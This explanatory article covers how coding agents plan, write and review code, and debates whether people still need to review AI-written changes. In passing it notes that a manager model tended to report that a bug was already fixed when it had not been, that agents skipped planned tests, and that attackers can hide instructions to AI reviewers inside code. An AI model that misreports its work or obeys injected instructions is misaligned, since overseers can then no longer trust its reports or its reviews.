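# AI systems that plan, write and review code, and where human verification is still needed

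## How coding agents plan, write and review a change

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read and edit a software project's files, run commands and tests, and try again when something fails. A person types a request in ordinary language, and the agent returns a change to the code. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Older AI tools, such as chatbots, only suggested code, which a programmer then had to copy into an editor and test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates the shift to 2025, when the company's Claude models began to run code as well as suggest it, and the amount of code each of its engineers added began to rise.

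Programmers check code before they rely on it because a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. Agents now take part in most of this checking by writing and running tests and commenting on proposed changes, including changes other agents wrote. How much checking still needs a person depends on which problems each kind of check can catch.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and an ordinary program, often called the harness, which carries out the actions specified in that text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how they interact in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call,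 such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call, which can take hundreds of calls for a single user request.

Codex makes each call to the model independently, so the model's only information about the task is in the prompt. The prompt grows with every step, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter set of items that represents it.

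An agent corrects itself when a tool returns useful feedback, such as a failed test or an error message, which is added to the prompt and informs the next attempt. A mistake that no tool reports can easily remain in the code. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message, usually a short statement that the work is done. The basic loop has no separate step to check this statement against the files.

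### One change, from request to release

Suppose a manager at a company that sells software by subscription asks for a feature that lets customers download their invoices from the account page. The request leaves open whether every employee of a customer may see the invoices, and whether a customer who has cancelled keeps access. It also omits the rule that customers must not get each other's invoices, which is so obvious that nobody would think to write it down. A person can settle these points before any code is written, in a specification (a written statement of what the code must do). Otherwise, the agent can ask about them or guess.

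The agent then explores the repository, which holds the project's code and its history. It looks for the code behind the account page, the place where the database stores invoices, and any similar code it could reuse. It then draws up a plan to add a new web address that returns the invoice as a PDF, a button that links to it, and some tests. Codex has a built-in tool for keeping such a plan up to date. A person may read the plan and correct it at this stage, when a correction takes only one sentence. Some developers have one model plan and another write the code.

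People still seem to make most of the planning decisions, at least when they are present. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. These figures are approximate because a model attributed each decision by reading the transcripts. The study excluded runs with no person in the conversation, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so the human share across all agent work is probably lower.

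Writing the code is the part people hand over most fully. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a typical small repair, in which the agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see what fails, edits the code, reruns the tests, fixes a problem found by a linter (a program that flags sloppy or suspicious code) and runs the tests again. In Anthropic's sessions, each prompt led to about ten such actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The person may watch, interrupt, approve individual commands, or do something else.

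Some of the tests will be new. A functional test runs the code and checks that it does what the request asked for. Here it might log in as a test customer, fetch that customer's invoice and check that a PDF with the right total comes back. A security test checks that something that should never happen is prevented. It might log in as a second customer, ask for the first customer's invoice and expect a refusal. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) grade agent-written web applications on function and security separately, running functional tests first and then prepared attacks. A successful attack proves that the program has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. No set of tests can cover every malicious input, so a program that withstands the attacks may still be vulnerable.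 And if the agent that wrote the invoice feature did not consider that one customer might request another's invoice, its own tests will probably omit that case too, and they will all pass.

The agent now opens a pull request, a proposal to add a set of changes to the main code, which others can check first. It comes with a description, which the agent can also write, and a diff, the list of lines that the change adds and removes. In a project written in Python the core of the diff might look like this, with a plus sign before each new line:

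```diff
+@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>/pdf")
+@login_required
+def download_invoice(invoice_id):
+    invoice = Invoice.query.get_or_404(invoice_id)
+    return send_pdf(invoice)
```

The code takes an invoice number from the web address, requires the visitor to log in, finds the invoice with that number and sends it. It works. It also lets any customer read every other customer's invoices by changing the number in the address. The repair is short:

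```diff
-    invoice = Invoice.query.get_or_404(invoice_id)
+    invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(
+        id=invoice_id, customer_id=current_user.customer_id
+    ).first_or_404()
```

Each line of the first version is ordinary, correct Python. The fault is a missing condition. A diff shows only what a change adds or removes, so a reader must already know the rule to notice that nothing enforces it.

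Opening a pull request usually starts automatic checks on a server. The project's whole test suite runs again to catch changes that break something elsewhere. Scanners run too. Some examine the code without running it and flag patterns that often cause problems, such as a database command that includes text a visitor typed. Others search for passwords left in the code or compare the project's outside libraries with lists of known flaws. Scanners work best on faults that look much the same in every program. The rule for who owns an invoice is specific to this company, so a general-purpose scanner may well pass the first version above.

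The change then goes to review. A human reviewer reads the diff, asks questions, requests changes and eventually approves or rejects it. An AI reviewer is a model that does the same job. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged into the main code. The agent that wrote the change can take the review comments as its next prompt and revise the code. A team can require a person to approve every pull request, but some agent-written ones are merged without a person reading them.

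Merging adds the change to the main code, and release makes it available to customers, perhaps minutes or weeks later. An agent with the right permissions can do both. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions used mainly to operate software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% in the seven months. A person may hold back the release, switch the feature on for a few customers first, or watch the error reports and withdraw the change if they look bad. Withdrawing the change is enough to fix a misplaced button, but not if a stranger has already downloaded an invoice.

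### Reading the code, running it, and deciding that it is what was wanted

When someone says that they "checked" a change, they may mean any of several things.

They may have read the code, which means going through the diff and working out what it will do, including in situations nobody has tried. A reader who remembers the ownership rule can find the missing condition above without running the program. Or they may have run the program. Someone who clicks the new button sees at once that long company names run off the edge of the PDF, which is hard to see in a diff. But that person is likely to click on their own invoices, which download correctly even without the condition.

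A reviewer may also compare the result with the purpose of the request. For example, if the customers who complained were accountants who need a whole year's invoices in one file at tax time, a button for single invoices is the wrong change, however carefully somebody has read and tested it. Software can run the tests and a model can read the diff, but neither has access to what the accountants said on the phone unless somebody writes it down.

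*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes relied instead on passing tests as evidence that it was correct. The paper also distinguishes reviewing and testing code from approving an agent's actions. A command that deletes data, or a file read that exposes a password, may leave no trace in the diff, in which case even a perfect code review would miss it.

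### What code review was for before agents

Michael Fagan of IBM made code reading a formal procedure in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). A small team, typically a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester, studied the material in advance and then met. One of them paraphrased the code aloud while the others looked for errors. They recorded the errors to be fixed later, and the moderator made sure this happened. The aim was to find defects early, when they take little work to fix.

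Most teams later replaced the meeting with a lighter practice, in which a colleague reads the diff on a screen when convenient. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied this practice at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), using interviews, surveys and review comments. Developers and managers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the comments were less about defects than that would suggest. Many were about making the code cleaner or more consistent with the team's standards. Reviews also spread knowledge between colleagues and kept the team aware of how its code was changing. Wu and colleagues note that the reviewers' greatest difficulty was understanding the changes.

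Agents affect these purposes unequally. A scanner or an AI reviewer can look for defects and enforce standards, and researchers can measure how well it does so. But review spreads knowledge only if people read the changes. In Fagan's time and in the Microsoft study, every change had a human author who mostly understood it and could answer questions about it. When an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it. If the reviewer is also a model, the company may have a working invoice feature that nobody on staff can explain. Anthropic quotes an unnamed employee who described days when everything breaks for reasons the employee cannot work out. This is a single anecdote, but one would expect this sort of trouble when review no longer keeps a team familiar with its code.

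### How many developers use agents, and how much code agents write

*AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports the largest recent survey, by JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools, including AI tools. JetBrains questioned more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Of these, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. The sample included AI engineers, infrastructure engineers, architects, data specialists and testers who program, but about nine in ten respondents were classed simply as developers. JetBrains weighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its products, the last to keep its customers from dominating the result.

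Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found lower rates of agent use: 31% of developers in its 2025 survey and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, according to Wu and colleagues. Use was growing fast in those months (Claude Code alone went from 18% of developers in JetBrains' January survey to 39% by the summer), but growth probably does not explain the whole gap between 59% and 90%. Differences in who answered must also matter. Our World in Data points out that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, and that the main survey changed its question about AI use in 2026, so its results can't be safely compared with earlier years.

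Developers can use agents daily and still write much of their code themselves. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the same respondents estimated how they had produced the previous month's code. On average, they attributed 47% to agents alone, 38% to themselves with some AI help and 27% to themselves without any. These figures add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints, so the first figure is only precise enough to mean "about half". The shares also varied widely. About 22% of developers said that agents wrote more than four-fifths of their code, while those who work mainly in C and C++ still wrote 38% by hand.

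Companies that build the models report higher shares. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, but adds that lines of code measure quantity over quality. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025. Sun and colleagues describe that code as "agent-generated", which goes further than Pichai did. Because the series begins in 2024, it very likely includes suggestions that a programmer accepted while typing. Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026) reports that by October Pichai was saying that the percentage had lost its relevance and that Google now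 tracks productivity and quality.

Pichai said in April that 75% of new code at Google was AI-generated "and approved by engineers", as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. So a person agreed to each change, but the percentage doesn't show whether that person read the diff, tried the feature or only saw that the tests had passed.

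## How developers divide planning and implementation between models

AI companies sell models of different strengths and charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. In June 2026, according to the vendor guide *Claude Code Models*, a million output tokens cost $5 from Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, $15 from Sonnet 4.6, $25 from Opus 4.8 and $50 from Fable 5. Input tokens cost a fifth as much. Resending the whole prompt at every step uses many tokens, and many steps are routine, such as opening a file or rerunning a test. Developers therefore want to pay for a strong model only where its strength matters. They usually guess that it matters most in planning, so a common split uses a strong planner to decide what to change and how, and a cheaper implementer to write the change.

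### One model, or a planner and an implementer

By default, Claude Code uses one model to plan, write and test code. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, that model is Opus 5.5 in new sessions for most types of account. What the model read while planning is normally still in its prompt when it starts to write, so nothing has to pass between models. A person can interrupt at any point, or use plan mode, in which the agent lists its intended changes and the person corrects the list in ordinary English before the agent makes any of them. Anthropic recommends plan mode for anything that touches more than two or three files, reasoning that a plan takes a few hundred tokens, while a wrong 400-line diff takes thousands to write and thousands more to replace.

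Aider, a coding tool that runs in a terminal, popularized the two-model version in 2024. In its architect mode, one model (the architect) reads the request and describes how to solve it. The architect passes only this description to a second model (the editor), which turns it into exact changes to the files. According to AgentWiki, the pair's best result on Aider's own code-editing benchmark was 85%. PromptLayer's *Aider architect mode* reports Aider's observation that the split can help even when the same model does both jobs, because each call then has only one task. This is an early hint that some of the benefit comes from planning as a separate step, whichever model does it. *The Architect/Editor Split* describes a similar tool that by default shows the architect's plan before the editor runs, so that a person can reject a bad one.

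Claude Code has a built-in setting called "opusplan" that uses Opus in plan mode and switches to Sonnet to carry out the plan. The models are currently Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The switch is also the natural point for a person to step in.

### Orchestrators and advisers

An orchestrator not only plans a job but also divides it among several workers, reads their results and decides what to do next. The independent researcher Rui Liu built one for *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026). A strong "manager" model reads the bug report and writes two or three exploration tasks, such as finding a function and reporting what it does. Cheap worker models carry these out in parallel and send back prose summaries. The manager may assign more exploration, up to three rounds, and must then write a plan with specific code changes. A worker implements the plan, and the manager reviews the result and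 either approves it or sends corrections, again for up to three rounds.

The manager has no access to the repository because, when Liu gave it the files, it tended to look at one and report that somebody had already fixed the bug. The limit of three tasks followed an early run in which the manager produced 317 exploration tasks for a single issue and crashed the system. *SWE-Edit* uses a lighter form of this arrangement, in which a main agent does the reasoning, one helper fetches the relevant code and another makes the edits from high-level plans. A person could read the manager's plan before implementation starts, but Liu's pipeline runs from bug report to finished patch without pausing for human review.

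In the adviser arrangement, a cheaper model, the implementer, works on the task from start to finish and calls a stronger model, the adviser, when it needs help. Anthropic has offered this as a ready-made tool since April 2026, and Anthropic's *Advisor tool* describes how the two models exchange information. The implementer makes an empty tool call, and Anthropic's server then sends the adviser the full transcript, including the user's instructions, the files the implementer has read and the output of its commands. The adviser returns a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long, which goes into the implementer's prompt. Because the adviser has no tools, it can't open files itself and sees only the parts of the project that the implementer has looked at.

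People have less oversight here than in the other arrangements. The advice arrives in the middle of a run, with no step for a person to approve it. Advice from Opus 5 reaches the developer's program encrypted, so the developer can't read it, whereas Opus 4.8 returns plain text. According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows the user a line reporting that the adviser has reviewed the conversation, and the user can open the guidance if it is readable. The user can ask for a consultation, but no setting forces one or limits the number.

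A good deal depends on whether the cheap model consults the adviser when it needs help. In Anthropic's tests, a short reminder raised the share of tasks passed by about 7 percentage points when a Haiku implementer had not consulted the adviser in its first turn. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet. Where the implementer would normally have waited until its seventh turn or later, an early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. In the invoice feature, a model that forgets the ownership condition gets no error that would prompt it to consult the adviser, because its code runs and its tests pass. Claude Code tends to consult the adviser before declaring a task done, which gives the stronger model one chance to catch the omission.

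### Better code, or only cheaper code?

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its adviser scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, and cost 11.9% less per task. SWE-bench tests give an agent real problem reports from open-source projects and count a problem as solved if the project's tests pass afterwards. The Multilingual version has 300 problems in nine programming languages, and Anthropic averaged five trials. Opus is the more expensive model, but its advice may have lowered the total cost by helping Sonnet avoid some mistakes. However, Sonnet alone ran with "thinking" on, so it could write out its reasoning before acting, which uses tokens. The advised Sonnet had thinking off and used a special prompt that Anthropic recommends for coding. Turning thinking off could explain some of the saving, and the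 prompt could explain some of the higher score.

Anthropic's other coding comparison is better controlled. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, every run had thinking turned off and none used the special prompt. The advised Sonnet again scored higher at lower cost. The announcement's most striking result is on a non-coding test, BrowseComp, which measures whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Haiku 4.5 rose from 19.7% to 41.2% with an Opus adviser. It still scored 29% below Sonnet working alone, but cost 85% less per task.

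These are a vendor's results for its own product, so Liu's experiment is a useful check on them. It used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the strong model and GPT-5-mini as the cheap one. The token counts are Liu's per-task estimates.

| Arrangement | Solved | Strong-model tokens | Cheap-model tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong manager, cheap workers | 62% | 6,600 | 60,000 |
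| Strong model alone | 60% | 30,000 | none |
| Cheap model works, strong model only reviews | 53% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Cheap model alone | 51% | none | 15,000 |

Splitting the work between the two models scored 11 points higher than the cheap model alone and 2 points higher than the strong model alone. The 2-point gain is four tasks out of 200 and could easily disappear in a second run, so the split roughly matched the strong model. Most of the gain over the cheap model came from the exploring and planning, since having the strong model only review the finished work added 2 points.

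Whether the split saved money depends on token prices. It used more than twice as many tokens because the workers read and reported on code that a single agent would have read once. By Liu's estimates, the split used 6,600 strong-model tokens and 60,000 cheap-model tokens, compared with 30,000 strong-model tokens for a single agent, so it is cheaper only if the cheap model costs less than about 39% as much per token as the strong one. GPT-5-mini was free to Liu. At June 2026 list prices, however, Sonnet 4.6 cost 60% as much as Opus 4.8, so splitting the work between them would have cost more than using Opus for everything.

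Liu also tried GPT-5-mini as the manager of other copies of GPT-5-mini. On a subset of 50 tasks, this setup solved 42%, against 44% for one copy working alone. The one-task difference is too small to show that weak management does harm, but the managed setup used about five times as many tokens. Whether the stronger model should be the manager is also unsettled. Liu cites work by Khattab and colleagues in which weak managers with strong workers beat teams of equally capable models by 31% on some benchmarks.

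*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning without a second model. It compares four models with and without a written plan that the model keeps up to date and sees at every step. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, the plan raised the success rate of the weakest model, Nemotron-3 30B, from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without a plan, more than two-thirds of that model's runs ended before it had edited anything. For the two strongest models, planning cut costs by 30% and 32%. Their success rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points, but neither decrease was statistically significant.

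The plan saved that money largely by removing steps in which the agent checked its own work after an edit. Fan and colleagues call these checks redundant, and judged by the benchmark's tests, they nearly were. But those tests mostly check whether the program does what was requested in the problem report. The lost steps matter for human review because an agent that stops as soon as its plan is complete has fewer chances to notice other problems.

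The models in all these experiments now have successors, and the case for splitting the work weakens as cheap models improve. According to Anthropic's documentation, an adviser helps less as the implementer's ability approaches its own. For its Fable models, the company advises users to describe the outcome, let the model plan how to reach it, and hand over whole jobs that they would normally break into pieces. Even so, Anthropic's *Building on the Claude Platform* (2026), a July session for developers, taught them to use Fable as an adviser and to decide which work to pass to other models. On this evidence, a split can bring a weak implementer close to the level of a strong model, but there is little sign that it improves a strong model's results.

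### What a split saves, and how quickly checking uses it up

Suppose a job takes 4 million tokens for planning, mostly reading code, and 10 million for writing and testing. Suppose also that the strong model costs $5 per million tokens and the cheap one $1, whether the tokens are input or output.

- The strong model alone costs 14 × $5 = $70.
- The split costs 4 × $5 + 10 × $1 = $30.

The split saves $40. If a programmer's time costs $100 an hour, that saving is gone once the cheaper model's code needs 24 more minutes of human checking over the whole job. If the job produces ten pull requests, that is less than two and a half minutes for each.

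The example assumes that the cheap model needs no more tokens than the strong one, which favors the split. If the cheap model takes twice as many tokens to write the same code, the split costs $40 and the margin falls to 18 minutes. If it costs $3 per million tokens instead of $1, closer to the ratio between Sonnet and Opus in June, the split costs $50 and the margin is 12 minutes. But a plan that saves a reviewer half an hour of working out what a diff does is worth $50, more than the split saved on tokens. For a company that has people read its code, the effect on review time will often matter more than the price of the model. A company where nobody reads the code keeps the whole $40 unless the code later breaks.

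### Approving the plan and leaving the code unread

Developers may be tempted to have humans check the plan instead of the code, because a plan is a page of English while the diff may run to a thousand lines. If the plan is right and the agent follows it, the code should be right too.

However, a plan is short because it leaves things out, and a reviewer may need to see what was omitted. The plan for the invoice feature might read, "Add a web address that returns an invoice as a PDF to logged-in customers, add a button, add tests." A manager could approve that in good faith, and an agent could follow it exactly and still write the version without the ownership condition. A more careful reader would add "and refuse invoices that belong to another customer", but someone or something would still have to check that the code enforces the condition. A security test could do this, as could a specification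 precise enough for a machine to check, if someone writes one.

Even a careful reader can't catch some omissions in a plan, because nobody knows about them until the work is under way. Rui Liu calls this the planning gap and gives an example from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix needed an extra parameter that was missing from the manager's plan because the workers had not mentioned it in their reports. In one run, the worker realized this while writing the code, added the parameter and solved the task. In another run with the same models and settings, the worker didn't, and the task failed.

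A good result may require the implementer to depart from the plan. Liu compared three ways of instructing the worker on 50 tasks. Workers told to follow the plan exactly solved 52% and sometimes produced no usable change, because the manager had been wrong about how the code was laid out. Workers free to use their judgement throughout solved 54%, but some tried to improve code unrelated to the task. Giving the worker freedom on the first attempt and strict corrections afterwards produced the best result, 64%. The exact figures don't mean much with samples this small, since Liu saw identical set-ups differ by 10 points on small subsets. But the pattern matters to anyone who has approved only the plan, because that approval doesn't cover the code a worker writes when it departs from a faulty plan to repair it.

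Agents also depart from sound plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs by four models, including GPT-5 mini, under eight versions of a plan. The standard version told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and then test the fix. Three of the four models tended to skip the reproducing test. On a harder set of problems, compliance fell by 13% on average, and the two DeepSeek models often alternated between searching and editing without reaching the final test. Someone who had approved the plan could not have assumed that the agent had tested its fix.

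The study scores compliance as the geometric mean of three fractions:

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

Here PPC is the share of planned steps that the agent carried out, and POC is the share that it first carried out in the right order. PPF falls below 1 when the agent adds kinds of step that were not in the plan. An agent that finds the code, edits it and submits without any testing has done two of four planned steps, in order, and added nothing, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. An agent can therefore get a seemingly respectable score without doing any testing. When the plan was repeated every five steps, average scores for solved problems ranged from 0.71 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.92 for Devstral-small. The reminders also raised the number of problems solved, which suggests that agents partly lose track of the plan as their prompts get longer.

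Some departures from a plan are reasonable. GPT-5 mini skipped the reproducing test mostly on easy problems, where the report already showed where the bug was. Some agents failed problems with a plan that they solved without one, because the plan made them write a reproducing test and they got it wrong. The plans were also general routines for repairing bugs, so the study doesn't show how faithfully an agent builds a specific feature from a design. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones probably follow instructions better, but *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a November study of the written instructions that projects keep for coding agents, cites evidence that adherence is imperfect even in state-of-the-art models.

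### How experienced developers plan with agents

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers at work and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means accepting what the agent writes without looking at it closely. All the developers had at least three years of professional experience. Of the 11 observed developers who built something new, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent and one wrote a plan and asked the agent to polish it. Two of the plans had at least 70 steps, but the developers using them never let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. The typical participant averaged fewer than two steps per prompt.

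Nine of the 13 developers, all working in areas they knew well, carefully reviewed every change in addition to planning. One used the agent only for explanations and wrote the code himself. The remaining three were working in unfamiliar areas and did not necessarily read what the agent wrote. They watched its decisions, turned down software it proposed to install and tried out the result. One of them was building a login system from a 70-step plan and checked it through the user interface. This is very close to approving the plan without reading the code, and a mistake in a login system can give strangers access.

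The survey answers explain why so few would leave the planning to the agent. Of the respondents who mentioned following a well-defined plan, 28 thought agents were suited to it and 2 did not. For high-level planning, such as designing a whole system, 13 thought agents were suited and 23 did not. For business logic, such as who owns an invoice, and other work that needs knowledge of the field, the split was 2 to 15. Asked in effect whether agents can produce code that needs no changes or checking, 5 thought so and 23 did not.

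Huang and colleagues recruited their survey respondents from people active on AI-related projects, so these are not the views of sceptics. The responses are more than a year old, and the study allows that better tools may reduce the need to read every line. It documented experienced developers' habit of using the plan to keep each piece of work small enough to check, but did not measure whether those who planned most carefully shipped fewer faults.

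A plan makes the code easier to check. A reviewer who knows that the plan covers four files will notice if the agent changes a fifth, and one who has agreed on the ownership rule knows to look for it in the query. For a throwaway prototype with no real data, approving the plan and trying the result may well be enough. But I know of no result above that would justify stopping there for code that controls access to other people's invoices.

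### When a plan is wasted effort

If a button reads "Dowload invoice", an agent can correct the typo and run the tests before a planner has finished describing the problem. Rui Liu found that exploring and planning were pure overhead on simple bugs confined to one file, and Anthropic notes that an adviser adds less on short tasks, where there is little to plan.

Planning can also fail to help with harder tasks. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested a prescribed routine of research, planning, implementation and verification with GPT-5.4 on 80 command-line tasks. At a low reasoning setting, the routine raised the cost by 56% and solved no more tasks. At the medium setting, the agent solved eight tasks that it had failed without the routine and failed four that it had solved, while the cost rose by 6%. At the highest setting, it gained five tasks and lost two, and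 the cost fell by 7%. Fan and colleagues similarly found that Nemotron-3 120B, a mid-sized model, cost more with a plan on SWE-bench Verified and solved slightly fewer problems.

Anthropic's threshold of two or three files is a sensible rule for deciding when to ask for a plan, but not for deciding which changes a person should read. For example, someone tidying up the invoice query might delete the condition on the customer's identity because it looks redundant. This would bring back the original fault, even though the change touches only one line in one file and needs no plan.

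## The main positions on who must check AI-written code

Programmers disagree about who should catch errors in AI-written code, such as a deleted ownership condition. Some would leave it to other AI agents. Some want a colleague to read every change, while others want this only for changes that could do serious harm. Still others would have people write the ownership rule in a form that software can use to check the code for violations.

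### Ending mandatory human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the fullest case for handing review to agents. Monperrus, a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that coding agents are now good enough to make mandatory human review redundant. He bases three claims on earlier studies and ran no new experiment.

He first claims that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost than people. He says human reviewers notice surface problems but often miss deep logic errors, whereas an agent can trace data through the whole program and compare a change with every test. Linters already enforce simple style rules, and models can extend this to naming and documentation. A model that tends to write certain vulnerabilities can also search for them, and can check for known types more systematically than a developer skimming a diff. An agent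 can spread knowledge by explaining each change when it is merged, which he considers more reliable than a busy colleague's passing comments. He also lists team awareness as a goal, but doesn't argue separately that agents can provide it.

His second claim is that the arrangement most companies tried first, in which an agent writes the code and a person reviews it, is a dead end. Agents produce hundreds of plausible lines with errors that are hard to see in a diff, so the reviewer approves them because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too long. The company then believes somebody has checked the code when nobody really has. Because agents multiply the number of changes while reviewers' hours stay the same, the queue grows and reviewers read even less carefully.

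Reviewers approved changes hastily before agents existed. In *Party of One for Code Review!*, Beck admits he approved changes without time to understand them, though the newsletter's sponsor sells an AI reviewer. Monperrus also says that human review stops being an independent check once an agent writes the code. This is the weak part of the claim, since a person is surely more independent of a language model than another language model is.

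Third, he believes the drawbacks of human review already outweigh its benefits for routine changes, such as small features, bug fixes and updates to outside libraries. Review takes developers' time, delays releases and causes friction between colleagues, and none of these drawbacks is lessening. Meanwhile, as AI reviewers improve, there are fewer faults that only a person would catch.

He would keep human oversight for architecture decisions with lasting consequences, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. That last exception may be very large. The invoice download is a small feature, which he would let agents approve, yet its correctness depends on an ownership rule that nobody wrote down. An agent that doesn't know about the rule can't tell that a person needs to check the change.

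Monperrus answers five objections:

- An AI reviewer may silently approve a fault where an unsure person would speak up. He would require several different models to agree, and train them to report uncertainty.
- The writing and reviewing models may share blind spots. He would give the security check to a model that specializes in security.
- Architecture needs human judgement. He agrees, but thinks it belongs in design documents and separate architecture reviews, because people reviewing individual changes rarely discuss it.
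- Ethical questions, such as whether a change invades users' privacy, also need human judgement. He would settle them in the requirements and by monitoring the software after release.
- An attacker can hide instructions to the AI reviewer in the code itself, a trick called prompt injection. He concedes that no defence fully solves this.

In a longer version of the paper, Monperrus lists research the field still needs, starting with a comparison of agents and human reviewers on changes with known faults. Without that comparison, he writes, claims about which is better "rest on proxy evidence". That must include his own first claim, which he calls a demonstration in the introduction. His evidence is that agents fix reported bugs, write review comments similar in quality to people's, and do well on tests of finding vulnerabilities. But noticing a bug takes a different skill from fixing one that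 has already been reported.

For defects, the first claim, that agents review code better than people do, is a plausible guess. The third claim depends on it, because someone would have to count the faults that only a person would catch before saying they have become too few to matter. The second claim could be true without it, because human review could be an empty formality even if agents were no better at it. But in that case, handing the job to agents would only replace one formality with another.

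In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) describes working without reading any implementation code. He writes the requirements himself, has agents implement them and different models review the result, and then tries the software as a user would. He says it isn't safe to stop reading code, but he accepts some extra bugs in exchange for speed, partly because agents can fix them quickly.

### A person who understands and answers for every change

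Greg Foster, a co-founder of the code-review company Graphite, wants people to keep signing off on pull requests. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) quotes him as saying he doesn't ever see agents becoming "a stand-in for an actual human engineer" in that role. Foster adds that a company takes a huge risk if it ships code that no person has read or understood.

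Foster gives his reasons in Stack Overflow's podcast episode *To write secure code, be less gullible than your AI* (2025). A reviewer normally has some trust in a colleague, who may have passed a background check, leaves a record of every action and will be back at work tomorrow. None of this applies to a model, so its code needs closer reading, but the volume of code leaves reviewers less time for each change. He also worries that programmers who prompt an agent learn less about the surrounding system than those who write code by hand, which makes careful review more important.

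Foster calls people average or mediocre at reading code, and recommends changes of roughly 100 to 500 lines because reviewers tend to approve longer ones without close scrutiny. He regards an AI reviewer as a very flexible linter, to be used alongside tests and human review.

His company has a stake in this. Graphite sells an AI reviewer and tools for human reviewers, and Fortune (2025) reported its acquisition by Cursor, whose main product writes code. Refactoring's *How Graphite ships*, a profile made in partnership with the company, mentions a vision of AI deciding which changes need human review, instead of a person reading everything.

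John Allspaw of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs makes the best argument for human reviewers. In *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, a direct reply to Monperrus, Allspaw (2026) accuses him of the "substitution myth", which means splitting a person's work into functions, showing that a machine can perform each one, and declaring the person redundant. This reasoning leaves out the person's ability to combine the functions and adapt to circumstances that nobody planned for.

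According to Allspaw, when an experienced engineer can't follow a diff, the confusion shows that the code is too complex or its purpose unclear. A model can process almost any code, so it gives no such signal. A human reviewer may also question whether the change should exist, or know things that aren't in the repository, such as that the service failed last Tuesday or that the legal department has asked the team to stop recording a certain field. People read more carefully when they must answer for an approval, an incentive that agents lack. Allspaw also thinks that experienced engineers easily notice what is missing from a change and that models tend to be poor at this, which is the point most relevant to the invoice feature.

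In *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer Glyph supports this position only in part. Glyph thinks people are bad at catching bugs because they tire and overlook what they aren't looking for. Review still introduces newcomers to the team's habits, lets them challenge those habits, and shows which mistakes are common enough to deserve an automatic check. But a model doesn't learn from a reviewer's comments as a colleague would. Glyph concludes that teams can't rely on review to inspect a model's output and should strengthen their automatic checks.

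Two of Allspaw's other arguments also depend on having a human author. He says that reviewers adjust their scrutiny to what they know of the author, and that author and reviewer learn from each other. Whoever prompted the agent can take the author's role, but only by understanding the change well enough to discuss it, since a signature alone would achieve very little.

It's also unclear how much a person needs to understand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. Foster's and Allspaw's arguments require only that somebody understands each change, rather than the whole program, but judging a change takes some knowledge of the code around it.

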